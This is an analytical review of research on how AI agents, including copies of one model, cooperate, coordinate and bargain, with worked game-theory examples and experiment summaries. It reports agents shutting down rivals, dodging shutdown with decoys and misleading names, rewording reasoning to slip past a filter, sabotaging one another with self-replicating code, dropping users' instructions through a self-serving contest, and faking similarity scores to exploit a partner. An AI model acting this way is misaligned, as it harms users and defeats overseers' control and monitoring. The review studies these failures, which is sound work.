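In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) found that telling models they were playing against themselves changed how much they contributed in a repeated public goods game. This could be because models favor copies of themselves, or because they predict that a copy will make the same choice.

In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Cuhel, Za and Panos (2026) tested whether models cooperate with copies of themselves out of favouritism or because they expect copies to decide as they do. Across seven frontier models and more than 200,000 decisions, they varied whether the partner was a copy and whether the model could expect it to reach the same conclusion. When the models could expect the same conclusion, they cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy. Their cooperation with copies therefore came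 from an inference about how the partner would decide.

The same study found that models from different families could react in opposite ways to an identical instruction to be "rational". This is less surprising given that decision theorists also disagree about what rationality requires in these games. A principal who adds this line to an agent's instructions could therefore make the agent more or less cooperative, depending on the model.

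If agents respond to expected similarity rather than identity, an agent will treat a copy of itself differently only if it has some reason to think they will decide alike. Agents may not recognise their copies. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models whether they had written particular texts, and most were right less than 90% of the time, which is the score a model would get by always answering "no" if it had written a tenth of the texts. An agent that reads a message from a copy may have little idea that a copy wrote it, unless someone tells it or the platform keeps a reliable record.

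Agents may also treat many models that aren't copies as similar. The five models that Kundu and colleagues scored came from four developers, yet most pairs got scores high enough to make a model that responds to similarity cooperate. If deployed agents reacted the same way, similarity-based cooperation could extend well beyond the roughly 28% of random encounters in which both agents come from the same developer. The argument's third step would then apply to more encounters than its first step suggests, though only among models that respond to similarity.

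An agent could also easily fake its way into such a wide group. To exploit Gemini, it could present a high similarity score from a meaningless test, wait for Gemini to cooperate, and then defect. Kundu and colleagues warn that people could use fabricated scores to manipulate agents in this way, and they advise against giving deployed agents similarity scores that nobody can verify. Even a genuine score would be useful only if it came from a test of how the partner acts when it could gain by defecting.

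## Copies that serve different people

Acting alike can help two copies in the prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't help when each wants to use its own principal's file format. If both insist, or both switch to the other's format, they still don't match. Yet according to the argument's fifth step, disputes will arise mainly with dissimilar agents. One of Hubinger's critics had already objected that humans are built alike and still fight, and experiments from 2026 test whether copies do too.

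### How copies come to want different things

As in the bike sale, a few lines of instructions are enough to set two copies against each other. If their instructions directly conflict, their shared diligence worsens the conflict, because an agent that is good at getting past obstacles will also try hard to get past the other copy.

Copies that work for one principal can diverge too. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that when a developer splits one model into interacting agents, the agents have private information that is hard to observe, and their goals can drift from the principal's. One reason is that each agent's context can hold only a limited amount of text. A copy that has spent an hour on a file has information about it that another copy lacks, so the two may reach different decisions about the file even if they have the same goal.

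Copies with the same instructions can still conflict if they have indexical preferences, for example if each wants to be the one that finishes the task. Anthropic described a possible case in its June 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos 5. Copies were solving maths problems, and the software that launched them sometimes accidentally put several in the same directory, where they shared files and a limit on requests. Anthropic mentions no contradictory instructions, but many of the copies shut down others that shared their resources, and tried to avoid being shut down themselves by using misleading names and launching decoys.

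If the user only wanted answers, it made no difference which copy found them, so each copy seems to have treated its own run as the one that mattered. But some copies didn't know what was stopping them. They blamed a filter that searched their reasoning for forbidden words, and changed their vocabulary to avoid it. These copies may have been defending their work against what they took to be a malfunction, not a rival. Anthropic observed only one such instance and calls the behaviour very rare. This case shows that copies can fight without contradictory orders, but it is weak evidence that they care about their own survival.

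Future training could make goals of this kind more common. Anderson considers a case in which developers give several agents one task and reward each for its apparent contribution. The agents would have an incentive to exaggerate their own part and to hide their work so that others couldn't take credit for it. Copies trained this way would all have learned to compete with one another.

### The format game between two copies

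In the format game, an agent gets 2 if both use its own principal's format, 1 if both use the other's, and 0 if they don't match. Suppose two copies choose at the same moment without communicating, and each insists on its own format with probability *p*. They reach a deal only if one insists and the other gives way. An agent gets its own format with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and the other's format with the same probability, so its expected payoff is

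2*p*(1 − *p*) + 1*p*(1 − *p*) = 3*p*(1 − *p*)

Agents that treat each other's choice as fixed don't reach the highest expected payoff they could get by both insisting with the same probability. If the partner insists with probability *p*, an agent expects 2(1 − *p*) from insisting and *p* from giving way. It is willing to randomise only if the two are equal, which requires *p* = 2/3. This is the only symmetric Nash equilibrium, and it gives each agent an expected payoff of 0.67.

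Two exact copies that know they will use the same *p* can pick the value that is best for both. This is *p* = 1/2, which gives each agent 0.75.

Partial similarity gives results in between. Suppose both agents insist with probability *p*, and one considers changing to *q*. By the definition of Kundu and colleagues' similarity score, its partner makes the same change with probability *b*, in which case the agent expects 3*q*(1 − *q*). Otherwise the partner stays at *p*, and the agent expects 2*q*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)*p*. Neither agent can gain by changing when

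*p* = (2 + *b*) / (3 + 3*b*)

Each agent insists with probability 2/3 when *b* is 0 and 1/2 when *b* is 1. When *b* is 1/2, each agent insists 56% of the time and has an expected payoff of 0.74, so even moderate similarity provides most of the benefit that similarity can offer here.

| How the agents choose | Chance of a deal | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both always insist | 0% | 0 each |
| Symmetric Nash equilibrium, *p* = 2/3 | 44% | 0.67 each |
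| Best common rule, *p* = 1/2 | 50% | 0.75 each |
| One always insists, the other always gives way | 100% | 2 and 1 |
| A coin toss that both can see | 100% | 1.5 each |

Going from the Nash equilibrium to the shared coin raises each agent's payoff by 0.83. Only a tenth of that gain comes from similar reasoning, and the rest comes from something that leads the two copies to take different roles. Even the agent that always gives way gets a payoff of 1, so its principal does better than under the best rule that two copies can follow independently.

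Similarity adds so little because the game rewards the agents for differing when it is seen as a choice between insisting and giving way. Copies are bad at differing, as Ballestero and colleagues found with their questions about cities and flowers. But the same game rewards matching, which copies are good at, when it is seen as a choice between format X and format Y. Whether copies reach a deal therefore depends on which habits they share. If both tend to choose the more common format, or the one that comes first in the alphabet, they get a deal every time. If both tend to choose "my principal's format", they never do, and their instructions encourage this habit.

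The shared coin is also more stable than the best common rule. If heads means format X and the coin lands heads, an agent that insists on Y gets 0 instead of 1, so even a selfish agent follows the coin. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. Under the best common rule, *p* = 1/2, a principal who made its agent always insist would get 1 instead of 0.75, and the other principal's payoff would fall to 0.5. If both principals did this, both would get 0.

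Two agents that can exchange messages can toss the coin themselves. Each sends a 0 or a 1, and they choose X if the digits match and Y if they don't. The result is fair as long as at least one of the digits is random, so neither agent has to trust the other. The messages must be simultaneous, or sealed until both have arrived, because an agent that saw the other's digit first could choose the result. The agents should draw the digits with code, since language models randomise poorly.

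If the agents can see that they have clashed and try again, even the best common rule does well. Half of all attempts succeed, so the agents need two on average, and each can expect a payoff of almost 1.5 if delay reduces the payoff only slightly. But here too, a principal could gain by making its agent wait for the other to give way.

### How older models played it

Game theorists call this game the battle of the sexes, after a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz et al., 2025) reports ten-round games among five models, including games between copies of the same model. The models all date from 2023 or earlier, so the results don't show what current ones would do. One player preferred football and the other ballet. If they chose the same event, the player who preferred it got 10 points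 and the other got 7. People often solve this game by taking turns, which would earn each player an average of 8.5 points a round.

Two copies of Llama 2 matched in all ten rounds, as did two copies of text-davinci-002, because they always chose football, even in the role of the player who preferred ballet. Two copies of GPT-4 matched in six rounds, two of Claude 2 in five, and two of text-davinci-003 in two. Ten rounds per pair is far too few to rank the models, but the perfect scores show how a simple habit of picking one option by name can settle a dispute, though always in favour of the same side.

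Akata and colleagues included a simple program that imitated human turn-taking and, as a courtesy, started with the other player's favourite option. When it played against a copy of itself, the two never chose the same option, because each began with the other's favourite and then both switched in every round.

GPT-4 matched this program only half the time, because it kept choosing its own favourite. It could still predict the program's next move, correctly from the fifth round on when it was playing and from the third when it was only watching. When the researchers had it predict before each choice, it began taking turns in the fifth round. Two copies of GPT-4 that both predicted first matched in all ten rounds, but always on the first player's favourite.

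In an experiment with 195 people, GPT-4 coordinated with them more often when the same prompt had it predict the other player's move before choosing its own. Newer models may not need the prompt, since many of them already reason before answering. The frontier models that Sinishaw and colleagues tested probably used the labels "Player 1" and "Player 2" to choose different actions. The same labels would work here, with both copies using Player 1's format.

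### Three copies, three programming languages

In its August 2026 study, Anthropic tested a much messier dispute, modelled on behaviour it had seen in real use. In each episode, it started three copies of one Claude model on separate machines and told each to rewrite the same program, which ran on a fourth machine, in a different language. The languages were Rust, Go and TypeScript, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*. At first, no copy knew that the others existed. Each model went through 120 episodes of up to four hours each.

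The copies of every model soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them, and they began to sabotage one another. They disabled each other's accounts, ran programs that kept shutting down rival work, and disguised their own code, sometimes as another agent's and sometimes as routine maintenance. Some of the hostile code could copy itself.

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four groups by how the conflict ended. It ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. The remaining episodes never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or didn't settle, including dozens that were still unresolved after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

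These figures describe only how the episodes ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by locking the others out and later reversed this. Anthropic counted these runs as truces, so the 98% is not the share of runs that stayed peaceful. Anthropic also notes that a more capable model can use force sooner, and that a model's ability to make peace doesn't simply rise with its other abilities.

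All the fighting was between exact copies, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that disputes arise mainly between dissimilar agents. The experiment doesn't show whether similarity made the fighting milder or worse, because Anthropic didn't run mixed groups of models for comparison. The large differences between models show that equally similar groups of agents can behave very differently. It is unclear whether Mythos 5 makes peace because Anthropic deliberately trained it to or as a side effect of other training.

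The best common rule would have helped these copies even less than two agents with different file formats. Suppose each of three copies insists with probability *p*, and they avoid a conflict only if exactly one insists. The chance of that is 3*p*(1 − *p*)², which peaks at about 44% when *p* = 1/3. This isn't a forecast, because real agents have hours to watch and negotiate, but it does mean that three copies need a way to take different roles even more than two do.

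Similarity could also have helped a copy that knew it faced copies. By imagining that its own instructions had said "Go" instead of "Rust", it could have correctly inferred that the others were trying to rewrite the program and wondering who was interfering. In the episodes that ended well, agents often realised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. Anthropic attributes the worst behaviour of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to their repeated failure to consider what the others wanted.

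Opus 4.6 did much better in a project that gave it a rule for sharing work. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of the model work on one codebase. Over two weeks, they wrote a 100,000-line compiler. Anthropic explains that a copy claimed a task by adding a small file to a shared folder. If two copies claimed the same task, the version-control software accepted one claim and the other copy had to choose again.

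This lock served the same purpose as the coin. It worked smoothly because all 16 copies shared the goal of building the same compiler, and it didn't matter which copy did which task. In the language conflict, a lock would have let the first copy to arrive choose the language. The other two users would still not have got what they asked for, but their agents would have found out within minutes and could have reported back before anyone did any damage.

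*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, cautions against reading the percentages as accident rates. The researchers gave the agents contradictory tasks on purpose, along with full administrative rights, a combination the commentary describes as rare in normal use. The experiment is much better evidence of how copies behave in a conflict than of how often conflicts occur. The clash over maths problems was an accident, the only one of its kind that Anthropic reported in the system card.

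### Truces that abandon an instruction

A truce is the best of Anthropic's four endings for the agents, but whether it is good for their principals depends on the terms. In many of the episodes that ended well, the agents apologised, removed their hostile code, explained the conflict in writing and asked a person to step in. This causes some delay but lets people choose the language.

In several episodes with Mythos 5, the agents chose the language themselves by comparing the program's performance in each one and keeping the winner. The agent told to use Rust thought Rust would probably win, and described its own proposal as "self-serving but genuinely principled". One reasoning trace included a reminder to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents accepted the loss and abandoned their users' instructions.

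All three agents had agreed to the contest, but choosing performance as the criterion largely decided the winner. A user who asks for TypeScript may care very little about speed and may want a program that its maintainers can read. Similarity may have made the other two agents easier to persuade, since an argument that looked principled to one copy would probably look principled to the rest. It could also have protected them, because the Go agent needed only to ask itself what it would have proposed in the Rust agent's position.

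*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* concludes that the truce succeeded but the delegation failed, because two of the three users lost what they had asked for. The criticism is fair, but no outcome could have satisfied all three users, so counting completed instructions is not a valid way to judge the endings. The contest completed one of the three instructions, but so would a lockout, and a truce that waits for a person completes none until the person replies. A better test is whether the people whose instructions are dropped find out in time and have a say. A request for help passes this test, while a contest among the agents fails it, even if the contest is much less destructive than a lockout. Anthropic counts both requests for help and contests as truces, so the 98% figure doesn't show how often people got to decide.

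How much a principal loses when its agent concedes also matters. In the format game, an agent that concedes still gets 1 for its principal, so a principal who wants a deal would normally approve. But a Rust version doesn't even partly satisfy an instruction to rewrite a program in Go. An agent that concedes in that case is guessing that its user would prefer a working program in the wrong language to an endless fight. The guess may well be right, but the user could check it in a minute.

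The counterargument is that people delegate work because they don't want to answer such questions. An agent that stops at every conflict isn't much use overnight. Anthropic acknowledges a tension between wanting agents to make important decisions unsupervised and wanting them to stop and defer to a person when the situation is ambiguous. Three incompatible orders for one program seem a clear case for stopping, but two agents that want the same meeting room at ten o'clock could reasonably settle it themselves.

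Training agents to concede more readily would carry its own risk. Anderson points out that developers want agents to stay focused on their assigned goals instead of adopting a group's, but not so stubbornly that they take extreme action. An agent that gives up its user's instruction whenever its peers agree on something else would fight less, but would also be easier to draw into a group's misbehaviour. Training only for a high truce rate could make this problem worse.

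*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* recommends rules that the agents can't renegotiate. The system would cap their use of resources, grant only the permissions they need, and return the decision to people when instructions conflict. Someone other than the agents would judge whether the work met the user's request. Narrower permissions would have prevented most of the lockouts, whatever the agents thought of each other. But these rules require someone with authority over the whole system, so a company can impose them on its own agents much more easily than two companies can on agents negotiating a contract.

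### What a shared sense of fairness can add

Copies probably have one advantage in these disputes, a shared idea of what is fair. If they can divide what they are arguing over, they can settle halfway between their positions, as in the bike sale. Agents with different standards of fairness can fail to agree even if each makes an offer it considers generous.

A file format can't be divided, but one side can compensate the other. If the side that keeps its format pays the other 0.5, both end up with 1.5 whichever format they use. The payment could also be work, such as writing the program that converts the files. Neither agent then has a reason to hold out, and the dispute becomes like choosing which side of the road to drive on. The agents can settle it with one message, or by a shared habit if they can't talk. This is the most promising way for similarity to reduce disputes as well as miscoordination.

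Shared training best helps copies reach agreement when the standard they apply depends on little private information. Suppose two copies serving different principals need a common format, and both accept that the side with more to lose from switching should keep its own. Each has read only its own principal's files and heard only its own principal's complaints, so each may sincerely conclude that its side has more to lose. A coin toss would avoid this disagreement, but it ignores how much each side would lose. If switching would take one principal a day's work and the other a month's, the principal facing a month's work would have to switch half the time.

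The copies could share what they know, but each principal would then gain if its agent exaggerated. A copy might well suspect the other of exaggerating, since it knows what it would be tempted to say in the other's position. If both copies were honest and believed each other, they could find the better format quickly. Their shared training makes that easier only if neither principal has told its agent to bluff, and neither agent can check this because it can't see the other's instructions.

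Copies could also choose a procedure by asking what they would have accepted before they knew whom they would serve. Two copies of one model can plausibly ask this, since either could have received the other's instructions. A copy that didn't yet know its side in the format game would prefer the coin, worth 1.5, to independent choices, worth at most 0.75. In the language conflict, it would have no reason to favour a contest that suited Rust.

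Once an agent can identify its side, it still has to accept the result. In the format game it will, because continuing to fight would reduce its payoff from 1 to 0. In the language conflict, the losing agent gains nothing by conceding, so it will concede only if it gives some weight to the damage a fight would do or to fairness itself. The losing copies of Mythos 5 did concede. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 also each faced copies of themselves, but in most of their episodes the three copies never reached an agreement they could honour.

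## Bargaining between agents from different model families

When two copies of Mythos 5 gave up their users' programming languages, they accepted reasoning from the third copy that they might have come up with in its place. An agent from another developer might find the same reasoning less convincing. This is one reason to expect, in line with the five-step argument, that disputes will arise mainly between dissimilar agents.

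Suppose agents for two companies must divide 10 units earned from a joint project. Each agent names the share it wants at the same time, without talking. If the demands add up to 10 or less, each agent gets what it asked for. If they add up to more, neither gets anything. One company did 70% of the work, and its agent thinks shares should match contributions, so it demands 7. The other agent thinks partners should share equally, so it demands 5. The demands add up to 12, so both get nothing, although neither asked for more than it considered fair.

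| Rule of the agent whose company did more | Rule of the other agent | Demands | Units paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Equal shares | 5 and 5 | 10 |
| Contribution | Contribution | 7 and 3 | 10 |
| Contribution | Equal shares | 7 and 5 | 0 |
| Equal shares | Contribution | 5 and 3 | 8 |

Two agents with the same rule always divide the full 10. If their rules differ, and each is equally likely to represent the company that did more, their combined total averages 4.

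Dissimilar agents may also be worse at predicting each other. If the agent that wanted 7 had known its partner would demand 5, it could have demanded 5 too. An agent facing its own copy can make this prediction by asking what it would demand in the copy's place. According to *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), one option is guaranteed to stand out for everyone only under strong assumptions, for example that the players agree on how prominent each option is and break ties the same way. Copies are more likely than dissimilar agents to meet these conditions.

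Agents from different model families also lack a reason for restraint that similarity can provide. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that its partner will demand 4, and otherwise expects it to demand 5. Demanding 6 then yields 5.4 on average, which is better than the certain 5 from demanding 5. Now suppose there is also a 20% chance that the partner will demand whatever the agent demands. Demanding 6 then yields only 4.3 on average, while demanding 5 still yields 5.

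Finally, one agent may be a better bargainer than the other. This is more likely to affect who gets the better terms than whether they reach a deal.

### When several standards are reasonable

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes the clash of fairness rules more generally. It represents a standard of fairness as a welfare function, a formula that scores each outcome for the group as a whole. Normative disagreement occurs when developers train agents separately on inconsistent welfare functions.

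The file format game leaves little room for such disagreement because it is symmetric. The same solution, a fair coin toss that both agents can see, can be optimal under every welfare function that treats the agents interchangeably. Agreement is harder in asymmetric games. Suppose two agents get 4 and 1 if both choose option A, 2 and 2 if both choose option B, and nothing if they choose differently. Maximizing the total payoff favors A, while maximizing the smaller payoff favors B. A third standard, proposed by John Nash, maximizes the product of the two payoffs. Both options score 4 on it, but a fair coin toss between them gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which score 4.5. These reasonable standards therefore lead to three different solutions, and if one agent insists on A and the other on B, both get nothing.

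Stastny and colleagues trained small agents with learning methods designed to produce cooperation, then tested them with partners from the same training run or from separate ones. In games like the prisoner's dilemma, which have one obvious cooperative outcome, separately trained agents typically still cooperated. In lopsided bargaining games, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if they had the same welfare function, and much worse if they had different ones. Even an identical training method didn't guarantee a common standard, because separate runs of one method with no explicit welfare function settled on different deals, and the resulting agents failed to cooperate with each other.

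Agents can avoid many of these failures by accepting more than one standard. Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a set of acceptable welfare functions and had it pick again when its partner seemed to be following a different standard rather than cheating. In the lopsided game, coordination then failed only if the two sets had nothing in common. But an agent that accepts two standards will follow whichever one a less flexible partner insists on. Each principal therefore has a reason to make its own agent insist on the standard that principal prefers, and if both do so, the original coordination failures return.

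### Do model families disagree about fairness?

The agents in that experiment had learned only their game. Language models are all trained on much of the same human writing about fairness, so models from different developers may disagree less. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) gives some support for this. In one problem, only one allocation was perfectly equal. People chose it more often than any other, in 33% of their answers. GPT-4o chose it once in 100 answers, and the other models never did. The models tended to prefer economic efficiency, so on this question they were more like one another than like people.

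Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including a repeated demand game. Claude models demanded between 32% and 41% of the total, while OpenAI's newest models demanded more. When models played one another, their average demands fell between 32% and 51%. Two agents demanding 51% each would exceed the total by only 2 percentage points, while two demanding 32% each would leave more than a third unclaimed. Individual demands vary around these averages, so some pairs will still demand more than the total, but overall these models are more likely to demand too little than too much.

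The families differed much more in whether they cooperated than in how they bargained. In repeated social dilemmas, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Knowing a model's developer helped predict its cooperation rate more than knowing its size or generation. More cooperative models didn't demand less when bargaining. If these results carry over to deployed agents, defection may be a bigger problem between families than disagreement over how to split the gains.

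In the demand game, neither player has contributed more or needs more, so almost any standard of fairness leads to an equal split. Two model families could therefore agree in this game and still disagree about the joint project.

### Similar representations and joint success

In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity of models' internal representations rather than judging similarity by developer. They paired 23 open-weight models from eight families in all 276 possible combinations, including each model with itself.

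To compare two models, Potter and colleagues gave both the same texts and recorded the numbers that each layer produced at the end of each text. They then used centred kernel alignment, which checks, roughly, whether texts that are close together in one model's representation are also close together in the other's. It works for models of different sizes and gives a score from 0 to 1. They averaged this score over every pairing of a layer in one model with a layer in the other. A model compared with itself scores below 1 because its early layers differ from its late ones.

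On general text from Wikipedia, the similarity scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.92. Pairs from the same family tended to be more alike, but the lowest score was for two sizes of Google's Gemma 3, so model family does not reliably predict this kind of similarity.

Each pair played four games that reward cooperation or coordination. Potter and colleagues estimated how much the scores would rise if similarity went from 0 to 1, adjusting for how well each model generally does. They repeated this with four collections of text (general text, two sets of mathematics problems, and questions that test truthfulness), so the table gives ranges.

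| Game | What the pair does | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| Word guessing | One model gives a one-word hint, and the other guesses the secret word | 58% to 88% |
| Public goods | Each contributes to a pot that grows by 30%, and they share it equally | 30% to 35% |
| Divide-a-dollar | Each demands part of a dollar, and both get nothing if the demands exceed it | 14% to 30% |
| Beauty contest | Each guesses two thirds of the average of both guesses | 3% to 5% |

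These gains are larger than any real pair would show, because no pair scored 0 or 1. The estimated gain in word guessing was 66% between the least and most similar pairs, compared with 88% across the full scale on the same texts.

In the other four games, which were creative tasks, the two models pooled ideas for a story, a fictional biography, a haiku or a list of the benefits of a holiday, and then each wrote its own version. More similar pairs produced fewer distinct answers, with no clear change in quality. As with dividing up work, similarity is a disadvantage when the agents ought to do different things.

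The link with cooperation remained after Potter and colleagues controlled for differences in model size and test scores, and for whether the models were identical, came from one family or split text into the same units. In the public goods and dollar games, it also remained after they controlled for the difference between the two models' choices. The link was strongest for the early layers, which they take as a sign that a shared understanding of words matters most. But they compared existing models rather than changing how similar the models were, so something else that similar models share, such as training data, could be the cause.

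The estimated harm from dissimilarity was largest in word guessing, where both models want the same thing and have nothing to divide. If dissimilarity mainly caused disputes over shares, the harm should have been largest in the dollar game. This result is a problem for the fifth step, because it suggests that dissimilar agents also fail by misunderstanding each other.

Percentage gains from different games are hard to compare, however, because they depend on where the scores start and how far they can rise. A pair that guesses 5 of 26 words correctly can double its score and still miss most of the words. Two models that already earn $2 each in the dollar game can gain at most 25%, because an equal split over five rounds pays $2.50 each. In the public goods game, every player starts with $100, so going from $150 to $200 counts as a 33% gain even though the player's profit has doubled from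 $50 to $100.

One can instead divide the gain by the gap between the best equal outcome and the outcome if both models are completely uncooperative. In the public goods game, these outcomes are about $371 and $100, and the effect of similarity was about $52 once the analysis accounted for differences in the models' choices, or 19% of the gap. In the dollar game, the effect was about 44 cents out of a $2.50 gap, or 17%. On this scale, the effect looks almost the same in both games. Similarity may still have a larger effect in word guessing, but the percentages alone don't establish it.

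The dollar game is also an imperfect test of disputes. Two models that each demand 40 cents leave a fifth of the dollar unclaimed without any conflict, and this lowers their score just as sometimes demanding too much would. The game also puts both players in identical positions, so it leaves out the unequal cases in which Stastny and colleagues expect standards of fairness to conflict.

### Do mixed pairs reach fewer deals?

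Few experiments have directly compared same-model and mixed pairs, and the clearest one goes against the fifth step. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), two agents bought resources from a common pool for their own private projects. They exchanged up to five messages each, then submitted their purchases separately. If together they asked for more of any resource than the pool held, both got nothing. The table shows how often this happened when the agents' goals conflicted most.

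| Pair | Rounds in which both got nothing |
|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-5 mini | 23% |
| Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% |
| Two copies of Qwen 3.5 Flash | 39% |
| Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini | 11% |
| GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash | 17% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash and Sonnet 4.5 | 29% |

Each mixed pair failed less often than two copies of either of its models. Yao and colleagues suggest that different habits may help agents avoid wanting the same things, though they didn't test this explanation. The advantage was smaller or absent when the agents' goals were more compatible. Under strong conflict, mixed pairs found the best possible allocation in 29% of rounds on average, compared with 33% for copies. The study tested only three models, none of them a current flagship, so the result may not hold generally.

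Communication mattered much more than the choice of partner. Without messages, copies of the same model facing strong conflict got nothing in 78% of rounds. Even with messages, agents often defaulted to splitting the resources equally when an unequal split would have earned more in total, so a shared idea of fairness can help agents agree on a poor deal.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had a buyer and a seller bargain over the quantity and price of a supply contract. Only the buyer knew how strong demand would be. They paired GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max with one another in 1,440 negotiations, and every one ended in a deal, as did every negotiation between two copies of the same model.

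The procedure probably explains much of the difference. Liang and Xu's agents took turns making offers for up to ten rounds, so they could try again after a rejection, and they made no profit without a deal. Language models also negotiate conservatively and accept most offers, whereas agents programmed to maximise their gains often refuse, according to *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025).

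However, in *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* (2026), three pairs of agents missed between 42% and 70% of the available deals, depending on how they communicated. One pair, a Claude Haiku model and a Qwen model, reached an impasse in most of its negotiations. Another pair, two small "nano" models, usually ran out of turns.

Copies of a model can also misjudge what other copies will accept. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had one Qwen model play three representatives who all had to approve a plan. In one game, a failed vote would leave their groups with 41, 42 and 42 points. The second group's representative requested a plan that would raise these to 51, 58 and 60. But the first group's representative, who decided what went to a vote, chose a plan worth 77, 33 and 71, and the second vetoed it. The first representative could have predicted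 the veto by considering how it would vote if offered 33 in place of 42. The representatives agreed on a plan that benefited everyone in only six of 60 games of this kind.

### Deals that favour one side

Agents can reach a deal that serves one of their principals poorly. In Liang and Xu's experiment, mixed pairs always reached a deal, but the terms depended on which model was on which side. When Qwen3-Max sold to Gemini 3 Pro, the buyer got 79% of the deal's profit. When they swapped roles, Qwen3-Max got 61% as the buyer. Across the three mixed pairings, swapping roles changed the buyer's share by 7 to 18 percentage points. Qwen3-Max was the weakest seller despite being a very capable model, so general ability didn't explain who did better.

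Copies didn't divide the profit equally either. The buyer got 38% when both agents were copies of GPT-5.2 and 91% when both were copies of Qwen3-Max. The Qwen3-Max split was more unequal than the split in any mixed pairing. A shared habit can favour one role, such as the buyer's, just as two copies of Llama 2 always went to the football. A principal whose agent has the less favoured role gains nothing from the two agents understanding each other.

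Project Deal, the market in which Claude agents traded employees' belongings, shows how a difference in skill can affect bargaining within one model family. Besides the version in which every agent ran on Opus 4.5, Anthropic ran two versions in which each participant had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. The participants didn't know which model they had.

For the same item, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more on average than one with Haiku, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. Opus sold a folding bike for $65, but the same buyer got it for $38 when Haiku was selling. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Part of their price advantage could come from finding better opportunities rather than from haggling.

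The participants hardly noticed the difference between the models' deals. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people represented by Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. A principal can see when a negotiation fails and send a different agent next time, but may never find out that their agent regularly pays a few dollars too much.

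Hard bargaining can improve the terms of deals but reduce their number. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models buy from and sell to one another and themselves. GPT-4o-mini earned the highest profit rate as a seller but closed few deals, while GPT-3.5 closed many at thin margins. Judging sellers only by their completed deals would rank GPT-4o-mini above models that earned more overall. The best sellers, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, balanced profit rate with the number of deals they closed.

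### Contracts and mediators

Some remedies work whether or not the agents are alike. In CoopEval, binding contracts and a third party that chose for the agents produced most of the cooperation that recent models otherwise failed to achieve. But those tests used social dilemmas, where everyone can see what the contract should require, whereas the agents in the joint project disagree about the terms. A contract can make a promised payment credible once they have agreed, but it can't settle whether 5 or 7 is fair.

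A mediator can prevent the impasse by imposing a rule, but the rule won't be neutral. Suppose the mediator takes half of the excess from each agent when their demands exceed the total of 10. Demands of 7 and 5 exceed it by 2, so the agents get 6 and 4, halfway between the two standards. If the second agent then raises its demand to 10, it gets 6.5 and the first gets 3.5. Each agent always does better by exaggerating, so both will learn to demand 10 and get 5 each. In effect, the mediator has adopted equal shares, and the company that did 70% of the work may reasonably refuse to use that mediator.

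Choosing a voting rule involves a similar trade-off between impasse and unequal deals. In an earlier experiment with GPT-4.1, Ali compared majority and unanimous votes among three representatives with conflicting interests. Under majority voting, 15 of 24 offers passed, and each of those 15 left one group worse off than it would have been with no deal. Only two offers passed under unanimity, and both benefited everyone.

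Giving the proposer more information can reduce impasses while keeping the veto. When Ali showed the Qwen proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, agreements that benefited everyone rose from 6 to 31 out of 60. This remedy doesn't require the agents to be similar, though nobody has tested it with mixed groups of agents. But it requires everyone's payoffs to be visible, and companies whose agents bargain with each other will often want to hide theirs.

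Hidden information also limits what contracts can achieve. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, give the example of two firms whose agents develop software together. A contract can require both to contribute, but if nobody can verify their effort, both may do the minimum. Huang and colleagues prove that no contract can eliminate the entire loss in such cases. The proof assumes that, under any available contract, self-interested agents will sometimes have a reason to depart from the best outcome. The argument therefore depends mostly on how common such situations are.

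Their solution is to build agents that also give weight to the total payoff. Suppose an agent maximises its own payoff plus λ times the total for both agents. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating costs the agent 1 and raises the total by 1, so it cooperates whenever λ is above 1, regardless of its partner. In Huang and colleagues' simulations of shared resources, such agents did better than selfish ones under every type of contract.

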